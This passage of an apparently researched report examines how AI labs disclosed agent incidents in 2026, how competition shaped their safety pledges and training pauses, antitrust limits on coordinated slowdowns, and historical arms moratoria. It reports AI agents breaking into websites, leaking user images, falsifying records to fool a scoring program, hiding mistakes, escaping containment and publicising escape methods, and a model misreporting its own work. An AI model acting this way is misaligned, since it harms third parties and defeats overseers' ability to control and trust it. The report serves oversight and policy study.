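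Competition may have contributed to the silence. Reuters published the story the day after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which the company's researchers had warned was harder to monitor than its predecessor. A company about to launch a product has a reason to avoid such news. But no published evidence shows that this was the reason, and fear of lawsuits or overload after the Hugging Face break-in would also explain the silence.

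Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, admitted that the company had no formal policy for publicly reporting serious incidents and called that "the big issue", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. OpenAI published a policy on 16 September. Any employee can now flag a case, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). OpenAI promises to publish clear cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve, but complex cases involving other organisations have no fixed deadline. The first six reports described models that hid mistakes, invented data, looked for login details or put files on the public internet. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* says this behaviour occurred in the previous six months, but Fried and Sabin date the earliest case to October, eleven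 months before the policy's publication.

OpenAI was searching about 50 petabytes of data for other cases, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026). By 26 September it had notified more than 100 organisations, including four Australian government bodies, according to Zahn's *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents*.

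A notice does not necessarily mean that agents broke in. According to *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026), agents only read public information on two US Securities and Exchange Commission websites. But Transluce found that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack a Department of Education website. The same day, OpenAI said that its agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users. According to *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity* (Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz, 2026), the company would not say whether the images showed real people.

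### Anthropic's disclosures

Anthropic has disclosed lesser incidents of its own. In November 2025 it reported that hackers, who it believed worked for the Chinese state, had used its Claude model to attack about thirty organisations and had got into a few of them. Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September and said it told the victims and the authorities while it investigated. Some security specialists complained that the report left out technical details that other companies would need to recognise the same attackers.

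People were directing the model in that case. In April 2026, Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos Preview described something closer to the OpenAI incidents. A researcher had asked an early version to escape from its test environment and send a message. It did, and then, without being asked, posted details of its method on several obscure public websites. Anthropic published this voluntarily, and no outsider had exposed it first. But the company chose what to include, and readers could not check whether it had left out anything worse.

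### What the law requires

California's SB 53, a frontier AI law that took effect in January 2026, requires companies to report some incidents, as does the European Union's AI Act. The Act requires them to report "without undue delay", and a voluntary EU code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, adds deadlines. Nolan wrongly attributes these deadlines to the Act.

| | California's SB 53 | EU rules for the most capable general-purpose models |
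|---|---|---|
| What counts | Death or injury from loss of control or from tampering with or theft of a model; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of fundamental rights; under the code, serious cybersecurity breaches |
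| Deadline | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Under the code, 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths and 15 for other serious harm |
| Who receives the report | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in urgent cases, an authority such as the police | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| What stays confidential | The reports, which are exempt from the state's public records law; the office publishes an anonymous annual summary from 2027 | The reports, which companies do not have to publish; officials must protect trade secrets |

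Tyler Johnston, who runs the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Nolan that the American laws would not cover the OpenAI incidents. He is probably right about the wiki, but the Hugging Face case is less clear. Nobody was injured, and SB 53 sets the threshold for a catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The clause on deception might apply because agents falsified records, but they did so during a hacking test, to fool a scoring program. A company's lawyers could easily conclude that it had nothing to report.

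The European rules fit the break-in better because they cover serious cybersecurity breaches even if nobody is hurt. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July, so a five-day reporting limit would have run out on 25 July. However, the Act's duties apply to models on the European market, and the model mainly responsible was for internal research only. GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part, was on sale.

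As The Next Web points out, the wiki doesn't fit cleanly into any of the code's categories, but OpenAI reported it anyway. The European Commission confirmed in September that it had received the report but would not say when it arrived, so the public cannot tell whether OpenAI told European officials before or after the press found out.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests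 before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders cannot judge who is right without seeing what the researchers sent and which rules applied to it. A company that gives evaluators access to its secrets needs rules about what staff may pass on. But evaluators who spend six days on site depend on employees to volunteer information the evaluators would not know to ask for, and the three dismissals may make other employees more cautious about doing so. The case is direct evidence about only one company.

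SB 53 might not have helped. It protects staff who work on catastrophic risks when they report a serious danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, and METR is none of these. OpenAI's reporting policy lets employees who disagree with a decision not to disclose raise it with senior leadership, which is of little use if senior leadership made the decision.

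### Comparison with aviation and nuclear power

The history of accident reporting in those two industries suggests five features to look for: a neutral body to receive reports, protection for people who report, coverage of near misses, information sharing among competitors, and notification across borders. AI does not yet have a complete version of any of these, though it has parts of most.

No organization does for AI companies what NASA does for American pilots, which is to collect safety reports without enforcing the rules. California's Office of Emergency Services comes closest, because the attorney general enforces SB 53. But the office may pass reports to other agencies, and the law does not guarantee that a report won't be used against the company that sent it. In the EU, the AI Office receives reports and also helps enforce the rules. METR has no power to punish companies, but it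 sees only what they choose to show it.

The law gives staff only narrow protection. California has its own rules, and since August 2026 EU law has protected people who report violations of the AI Act. The EU protection helps only if the conduct is illegal, and OpenAI may not have breached the Act through most of what its agents did. By contrast, pilots can report to NASA without first working out whether anyone broke a law.

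The legal duties mostly don't cover near misses, apart from SB 53's clause on deception. OpenAI's policy does, and several of its first six reports describe behaviour that harmed nobody, but the policy is voluntary and the company can withdraw it. Under a mandatory rule, the messages that OpenAI's team noticed in May might have reached a regulator six weeks before the break-in. However, a report helps only if someone recognises its importance, as United's warning about the approach to Dulles shows.

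Competitors do share some information. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed in 2025 to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, but privately and without any law requiring it. OpenAI published its technical report. It also told the maker of the server software about the flaws its agents had exploited, which protected every other company using that software. This suggests that rivalry does not prevent AI companies from sharing security problems, which they have long done. Sharing how a model came to misbehave may hurt a company more, because it can reveal how the company trains its models.

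OpenAI notified the Australian bodies itself, although no treaty required it to. EU reports go to the authorities of several countries at once, but only within the EU. AI has no equivalent of the nuclear notification convention, and any warning between the United States and China would depend on talks between the two governments.

### Counting incidents

The number of known incidents grew through the summer of 2026 largely because people were looking for them. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that independent researchers had found traces of the agents on more websites, including a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher. OpenAI's total passed 100 organisations only after it began going through its records. A company that had never searched would have nothing to report and would look safer than OpenAI, so every developer has a reason not to search hard. Incident counts therefore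 cannot show which company is the most careful, or whether competition has made companies hide more. They include only what companies chose to disclose and what outsiders happened to find, and agents that stayed inside a company's own systems would have left no traces on other websites for outsiders to find.

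## What AI developers promised and did under competition

The leading AI companies have promised in writing to hold back dangerous models, but several have made those promises conditional on what their rivals do. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic halted some of their most advanced training for a few weeks at a time.

### Promises that depend on rivals

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of safety rules for its models. It promised to pause training or delay release "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures", where scaling means building more capable models. It made an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. In October 2024 it added a broader exception in a footnote, saying it might relax its safeguards if another developer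 passed a danger threshold without adequate ones, because Anthropic's models would then add little to the overall risk.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause regardless of what its rivals did. It argued in the new version of its safety policy that if careful developers stopped, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic still promises to "delay AI development and deployment as needed" until it has a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, but only while it has a significant lead over its rivals.

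This is the clearest known case of competition weakening a safety promise, because Anthropic gave its rivals as the reason. The change may reduce safety less than it seems to, since a developer that pauses alone delays dangerous models only until its rivals catch up, unless they slow down too. But Anthropic gave up its promise not to add a dangerous model of its own to those of its rivals. It also judges for itself how long its lead is, and it would not have to delay at all if it were level with its rivals.

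OpenAI reserved a similar right in April 2025, in its Preparedness Framework. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements". It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards stricter than the rival's. Google DeepMind had written two months earlier that its use of its own safety measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

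The reasoning behind these clauses works better for misuse than for loss of control. A criminal who wants help with a cyberattack can already get it from the careless rival's model, so a second model with weak safeguards adds little. But every model that might escape control adds another chance of an accident. If a rival's model has a 10% chance of causing a disaster and OpenAI releases one with the same, independent chance, the chance of at least one disaster rises to 19%.

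Companies have also made promises without such a clause. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese company Zhipu, pledged "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. Each company set its own thresholds, and nobody had the power to penalise a company that ignored its own. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had secured so far to a team working on how to control superintelligence, but it dissolved the team ten months later. Jan Leike, who had helped lead the team, wrote when he left that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

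Before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had pledged to pause development if a model reached the "critical" level of risk in its framework, until it could build better controls. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that several outside experts thought the break-in might have reached that level. By late July, OpenAI had deactivated the research model involved but had not confirmed whether it met the threshold. The pledge is weak because OpenAI itself decides whether the threshold has been met.

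### Calls to slow everyone down

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic argued that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" AI development. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic's internal research institute would work with others on the systems needed for a credible slowdown, but that the company gave no specifics. OpenAI had argued on 3 June that democratic governments, not private companies acting alone, must decide the rules.

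"Pacing the Frontier", a statement that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed in July, was also meant to create an option to slow down. The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, particularly for AI that automates AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down yet. According to Nolan, the signatories included Amodei and several other Anthropic founders, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that the signatories he had spoken to did not want a pause.

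Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement within hours. The statement was not binding, so the companies gave up nothing by endorsing it. The statement is therefore better evidence of the staff's fears than of what their employers would sacrifice.

Amodei went further on 12 September, proposing three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei gave two reasons for the change. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and he feared that within six to twelve months a group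 of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the internet. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, the only one it could take alone.

Dave Karpf, who has spent years analysing technology executives' manifestos, doubts that these embedded evaluators would stay independent. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks, but in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), Karpf replies that the government requires bank supervisors and backs them with the threat of heavy fines. He argues that evaluators will eventually apply for jobs at the company if they earn a fifth of what the employees at the next desk earn, and that having the company's backers match those salaries would make evaluators depend on the people they are supposed to check.

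Karpf's broader objection is that the industry should not write its own rules. He believes that Amodei is sincere, but points out that all the proposals would benefit Anthropic and that it can drop them when they become inconvenient. He wrote that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public" two months before Anthropic sold its shares to the public.

There is some evidence that evaluators inside a company can report unflattering findings. After Anthropic let METR review its internal data and interview its staff, METR estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The finding was awkward because Anthropic was asking the industry to slow down. Unlike a bank regulator, though, METR could only report what it found and could not order the company to change what it did.

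On 29 September the White House announced a voluntary Accord on Super Intelligence, which Amodei says advocates similar steps across the industry. The accord gave embedded evaluators the government's support, but because it is voluntary, it lacks the legal force that Karpf considers essential.

In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei outlined a law based on five principles:

- companies must assess the risks of their models
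- government agencies, or organisations they license, must test and audit frontier models
- every frontier company must admit embedded evaluators
- a speed limit must prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors without human involvement
- the government must be able to block the training or release of models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety.

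These proposals answer much of Karpf's objection, since they would put government agencies in charge of tests that companies now arrange for themselves. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas. Anthropic would still have helped design the rules, and it already follows some of them, so complying would cost it less than it would cost a competitor that follows none.

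The fifth principle depends on someone being able to judge whether safety has kept up. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that the science of risk assessment is too immature to prevent disputes over such judgements, and prefers to limit the compute that companies use for AI research. Lifland also thinks many years of slowdown are needed to make the risk very small. The American lead is much shorter than that, so a domestic law could not be enough. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate.

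### Racing to set an example

Amodei argues that a company that fears AI should still build it, because a successful company can show that careful practices are possible and lead its competitors to copy them. He calls this a "race to the top". Recruitment is one way it happens. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

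Amodei admits that this strategy works best for the leading company, and that leading speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is therefore racing towards superintelligence to set a good example, which encourages its competitors to copy the racing as well as the example. He thinks the example doesn't justify the racing, because he considers even the practices at the "top" far from adequate. Amodei accepts that a company could also set an example from second place, though with less influence.

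One reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) defended staying in the race with a rough calculation. Suppose AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if Anthropic builds it quickly and a 60% chance if anyone else does. Anthropic would then make things worse by dropping out. But staying in gains the full 20 points only if Anthropic is certain to win and its presence doesn't make other developers hurry. If Anthropic has an even chance of winning, the gain is 10 points, and the extra speed could cancel that gain if it lowered every developer's chance of a good outcome by 10 points. The calculation also omits the possibility that other developers might join a pause.

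Companies seem to copy each other's safety practices. OpenAI and Anthropic both brought in METR after their agents misbehaved, and both announced training pauses in the same summer. This fits the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, in which players tended to match their rival's last move. But both companies were also responding to their own accidents, so it is hard to know how much of the similarity was imitation.

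### What the companies halted

In August OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model improves by trial and error, on the latest models it planned to release. It used the two-week pause to secure its research systems and expand its monitoring, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. OpenAI said the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that it would act alone in the meantime.

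Some people in the industry thought the July statement led directly to the summer's pauses. Roon, a popular AI commentator quoted by Fortune, welcomed the pauses but suggested that next time the companies should act before "any absurd loss of control events".

OpenAI's next pause also followed an incident. On 20 September, a research model got out of a restricted training environment and contacted an outside chatbot. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models and stopped running them with tools. It also decided to abandon that model's training and start again.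 It resumed frontier training about four weeks later, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

During that pause OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. The model was more capable than its predecessors, but *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that it was less honest than the previous one about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more likely to carry on with tasks without asking for permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, 2026).

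Anthropic announced the only long halt that did not follow an accident. It delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the company would use the time to protect the model's weights (its trained parameters) from theft and improve its alignment, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

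| Company | What it halted | For how long | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks in August | The Hugging Face break-in |
| OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | About four weeks from late September | A model's escape from its training environment |
| OpenAI | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled in September | Deception and unauthorised actions in tests |
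| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks from November | Precaution |

These halts set developers back, but perhaps not by very much. Parrack's estimate that OpenAI lost weeks to months in 2026 includes failed training runs as well as pauses. The cancelled release was partly an ordinary business decision, since few customers want a model that misreports its own work. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

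*Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay. Other news may have moved the price, and one day of trading is weak evidence, but the rise counts against the idea that investors will automatically punish a company for slowing down.

The US government had already forced interruptions on both companies earlier in the year. Anthropic suspended its best models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. The suspension evidently did not ruin Anthropic, which raised $81 billion in November in the largest initial public offering on record.

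### How much time the measures buy

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are usually within a few months of each other, and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months. Six weeks would be about half of a three-month lead over an American rival, or 12% to 23% of the lead over China. But Anthropic delayed only one stage of training and continued its research, so Lifland estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though the figure may be slightly higher.

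Given METR's finding about Anthropic's speed, the delay seems small. Even if the company made no progress for six weeks of a year, working at twice the previous year's speed for the other 46 would give it almost 1.8 times as much progress as in the year before.

Outsiders also cannot tell whether the delay changed the company's plans. Another reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have used its chips for the later stages of training anyway. Someone else replied that a fake pause would be so egregious that an employee would probably expose it. Embedded evaluators could check the company's schedule and chip use, and this would be a good test of whether such evaluators are useful.

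A different measure aims at recursive self-improvement. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei describes this as an experiment. For the law, he suggests an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend substantially. Lifland estimates how much each would delay two milestones:

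| Wait after each new model | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are median estimates with wide uncertainty. Lifland generously assumes that the longer wait begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. In these estimates, waiting 90 days before each new model does not add up to years of delay, because human researchers and older models keep working during each wait.

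Häggström calculates that if six more generations of models separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the point of no return, a 14-day wait for each would give humanity 84 more days. He calls this hopelessly inadequate, even though he assumes that all progress stops during the waits. He also criticises Amodei for supporting the longer wait without adopting it alone.

Amodei's position makes commercial sense. If each wait delayed Anthropic by the full 14 days and its competitors did not wait, a two-month lead would be gone after about four models. A single 90-day wait would be longer than the lead. A law would make all American companies wait, so only the lead over China would be at risk. But a company that knows a longer wait is safer and still waits only 14 days is choosing its competitive position over safety, and Häggström is right that the existence of competitors does not settle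 whether that choice is justified.

### A Chinese company's restraint

If Chinese companies are less careful than American ones, any delay by American companies could make the world less safe. One recent case counts against that assumption. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the strongest open-weight models, removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro to limit misuse. The Next Web reported in October that this reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Moonshot made this trade-off during a close race and before any known disaster involving its models.

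The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up only about a sixth of the improvement it could have had. It then published the weights, so no company can withdraw the model or monitor how people use it. Still, removing dangerous material from the training data suits an open-weight model better than teaching it to refuse requests, because users can train refusals away fairly easily. They can also train the missing skills back in, but that takes more work and expertise.

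This evidence suggests that Moonshot is less cautious than a company that keeps its most dangerous models behind monitored access, but not reckless. The evidence covers only one company and one type of risk, and it is little help in predicting what the Chinese government might do with a military system. Still, it weakens the assumption, used in estimating the downsides of an American pause, that Chinese developers are inherently careless.

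### Agreements that antitrust law may forbid

Competitors cannot simply agree to slow down, because the US Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise between rivals to delay releases may be one. Meaning to protect the public is a poor defence. In 1978 a society of engineers argued before the Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from cheap, dangerous designs. The Court rejected the argument because Congress had chosen competition, and the engineers could not override that choice by claiming that competition was unsafe.

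On 18 September four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in California. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claim that the companies agreed on a slowdown, mostly on 12 September. Amodei published his essay that day, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all publicly agreed with it. The plaintiffs argue that a slowdown would reduce the value of their subscriptions. They object to the companies slowing down together, which they call a "shortcut", but not to a company slowing down by itself.

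Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, writes that the evidence for the antitrust suit comes from the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver from the government, and Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for one. To win, the plaintiffs must show that the companies had an agreement, since companies may lawfully do the same thing for separate reasons. General support for slowing down, with no common speed or date, may be too vague to count as an agreement. The suit can discourage cooperation even if it fails, because companies that lose antitrust cases can owe three times the damage they caused.

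A company can legally pause alone. Competitors can also jointly ask Congress for regulation, because the Supreme Court has protected such requests since 1961, even when the regulation would limit competition. That probably covers the July statement. Irving's conditional pause is riskier, because a company that stops and announces that it will resume unless others follow could appear to be inviting its competitors to collude. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission acted against a publisher of newspaper inserts for making that kind of public offer, although its rival had not accepted.

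*Coordinated Pausing* proposes that developers pause when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. It describes four versions, which would probably face different legal risks. In the mildest, each developer pauses voluntarily under public pressure, without an agreement. In two others, developers agree to pause together, in one case whenever a shared auditor finds that any of their models has failed. These two are the most exposed to an antitrust claim, but they would also give each company the most assurance that the others were stopping. In the last version, the law requires the tests and the pause, so companies would be following a government order rather than an agreement with each other.

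Antitrust law therefore makes it hard for companies to end their race privately, but it does not stop the government from ending it for them. Amodei asked the government to mediate the discussions between companies "or at least enable" them. Congress could pass an antitrust exemption, and the president can sponsor voluntary agreements under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. Such an agreement would also partly answer Karpf's objection to private rule-making, if officials set the terms and the public could see them.

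### Did competition prevent restraint?

What AI companies did in 2026 disproves the strongest version of the race argument, that no company can ever slow down unless its rivals do. OpenAI twice stopped some of its training without waiting for its rivals, and Anthropic delayed a training run without being forced to by an accident. However, none of these halts lasted longer than a lead of a few months, and none clearly endangered the company's position in the race. This is what one would expect if competition allowed only limited restraint.

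Competition is not the only possible explanation. OpenAI may have paused for four weeks because its systems took that long to repair. Amodei believes people can build AI safely and is eager for its medical benefits, so he would have reason to keep pauses short even if Anthropic had no rivals.

The difference between Anthropic's 14-day wait and the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants for everyone is the best available clue to the effect of competition. Both figures come from the same person, about the same danger, at the same time. Taken at face value, they suggest that competition shortens the wait for each new model by 46 to 76 days. The true effect might be smaller, because Anthropic could reasonably want to test a short wait before a long one, or because Amodei might have found a long wait easy to recommend when Congress had not yet required it. If a bill requiring a 60-day wait came close to passing,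 the companies' statements to legislators about it would be better evidence of how much restraint they want when their competitors have to wait too.

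## Past moratoria and arms agreements

Rival countries have sometimes agreed to hold back a powerful technology and kept to the agreement for years. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons from 1958 to 1961, and five navies limited their battleships from 1922 to 1936. But the Soviet Union signed a ban on biological weapons a few months after deciding to expand its programme. History therefore contradicts the claim that no agreement to pause could hold, though it also shows several ways one could fail.

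### The nuclear test moratorium

As Burr and Montford (2003) recount in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, the three nuclear powers carried out 231 atmospheric tests between 1953 and 1958, and the fallout alarmed people around the world. At the end of March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was unilaterally stopping testing, which put the American government under great political pressure. That summer, scientists from both sides met in Geneva and concluded that 170 control posts could detect atmospheric explosions as small as one kiloton and 90% of underground explosions as small as five kilotons. On 22 August President Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union did the same. All three countries rushed through more tests in September and October, and then stopped.

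One country's announcement thus helped bring about a joint pause, which Irving hopes a single AI company could also do. But the Soviet Union had just finished a series of tests when it made the announcement, and it resumed testing before the joint pause began.

The moratorium consisted of separate declarations, and nobody built the control posts. Each side could detect a large explosion in the atmosphere without them, but a small underground explosion could be mistaken for an earthquake, and preparations for a test were easy to hide. In December 1959 Eisenhower said the United States no longer considered itself bound but would give notice before testing. France, which had not joined the moratorium, tested its first nuclear bomb in the Sahara in February 1960.

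On 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing. In his address *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (White House, 1962), President Kennedy said it had carried out more than 40 tests in two months, after many months of secret preparation. The United States resumed underground tests within weeks but was not ready to test in the atmosphere until April 1962. Kennedy said the Soviet tests had not produced nuclear superiority, but had given Soviet laboratories enough data for two or three years of work. He promised "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium". He also rejected keeping American laboratories on standby, saying that top scientists would not concentrate on an experiment that might never take place.

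Kennedy was arguing for new American tests, so he had reason to stress Soviet deceit. The Soviet promise covered only explosions, so the secret preparations did not break it. A pause that covered only AI training would have the same gap, since a developer could keep buying chips and improving its algorithms. But the other developers might be able to restart faster than the weapons laboratories did, because their chips and engineers would still be busy with existing models.

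The Japan Times' *Threat of nuclear tests hasn't died* (2011) says the moratorium was fragile from the start because the people who made nuclear weapons wanted to test them. Moore's *The British Government, Nuclear Testing, and the Arms Race, 1961–1962*, however, finds that neither Britain's armed forces nor its atomic scientists lobbied strongly for tests, and that its government was very reluctant to resume them.

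The three powers also failed to agree on a permanent ban, largely because of inspections. The United States at first wanted about 20 a year on Soviet territory and eventually considered five, while the Soviet Union offered two or three. Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". According to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, the Soviet government feared that inspections would reveal that it had exaggerated how many nuclear weapons it could deliver.

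In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain settled for a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where they could detect violations without inspectors. France and China refused to sign and later tested weapons in the atmosphere. The treaty ended the superpowers' atmospheric tests, which greatly reduced fallout, but it hardly slowed the arms race because both sides moved their tests underground.

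### The Washington Naval Treaty

After the First World War, Britain, the United States and Japan were planning large new battleships. According to 1914-1918-online, the Japanese delegation at the Washington conference put the three fleets' actual strengths at 147 for Britain, 100 for the United States and 70.5 for Japan. Britain nevertheless accepted equality with the United States because it feared finishing third if the race continued. A leader may therefore agree to limits if it expects to lose its lead without them, but American AI companies that are confident of staying ahead have less reason to agree.

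Five powers signed the Washington Naval Treaty on 6 February 1922. According to EBSCO, it limited their total tonnage of battleships and similar large warships to 525,000 tons each for Britain and the United States, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. None of these ships could exceed 35,000 tons, and the treaty stopped most construction of them for ten years. Japan had wanted 70% of the American tonnage, but American codebreakers were reading its telegrams and knew that it would accept 60%.

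The treaty had no inspectors and hardly needed them, because a battleship took years to build, usually in the open. The British Admiralty expected to hear of a new one "from one source or another". If a country had cheated, its rivals would have had plenty of time to respond.

Competition moved to smaller ships instead. Countries could build any number of cruisers of up to 10,000 tons with guns of up to 8 inches (Costlow, 2022, *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary*). Many of the new cruisers were as large as the rules allowed, and some Japanese ones were secretly larger. In 1930, Britain, the United States and Japan limited their cruisers too. A limit on the largest AI training runs could similarly encourage developers to put more effort into the later stages of training or to run more copies of existing models.

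Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty, and the limits lapsed two years later. It then built the two largest battleships in history behind screens. Foreigners found it easier to count the ships than to measure them, and American naval intelligence believed that the ships' 18-inch guns were 16-inch.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The United States renounced biological weapons in November 1969, before any treaty required it to, and soon destroyed its stocks. Britain had proposed a treaty that banned research and allowed on-site checks, but American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014). The Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its own programme at the end of 1971, months before countries signed the convention in April 1972.

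Part of the work took place in Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation whose laboratories and factories could pass for drug industry sites. The whole programme had 40 to 50 facilities and could have produced thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of receiving an order. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat.

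Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after a senior scientist defected to Britain in October 1989, almost 18 years after the decision to expand it. Even defectors knew only part of what the programme did. Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance to know about high-level decisions, according to a National Defense University paper. An AI agreement that relied on whistleblowers would face the same difficulty if a government divided a secret project into small parts.

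Leitenberg reports that American and British leaders and officials pressed the Soviet government about its biological weapons programme on as many as fifteen occasions between May 1990 and July 1991. Gorbachev, who knew about the programme, denied that it existed. Yeltsin admitted it in 1992 and promised to end it, but talks on access to the military laboratories collapsed in 1996. Three of those laboratories were still closed to outsiders in 2014.

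This case supports a complaint by the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), which is sceptical of arms control, that American governments want to protect agreements and so seldom act on violations. The United States and Britain said little in public at the time, partly because they did not want to weaken Gorbachev. But governments do sometimes act. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of violating a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, and in 2019 it left the treaty.

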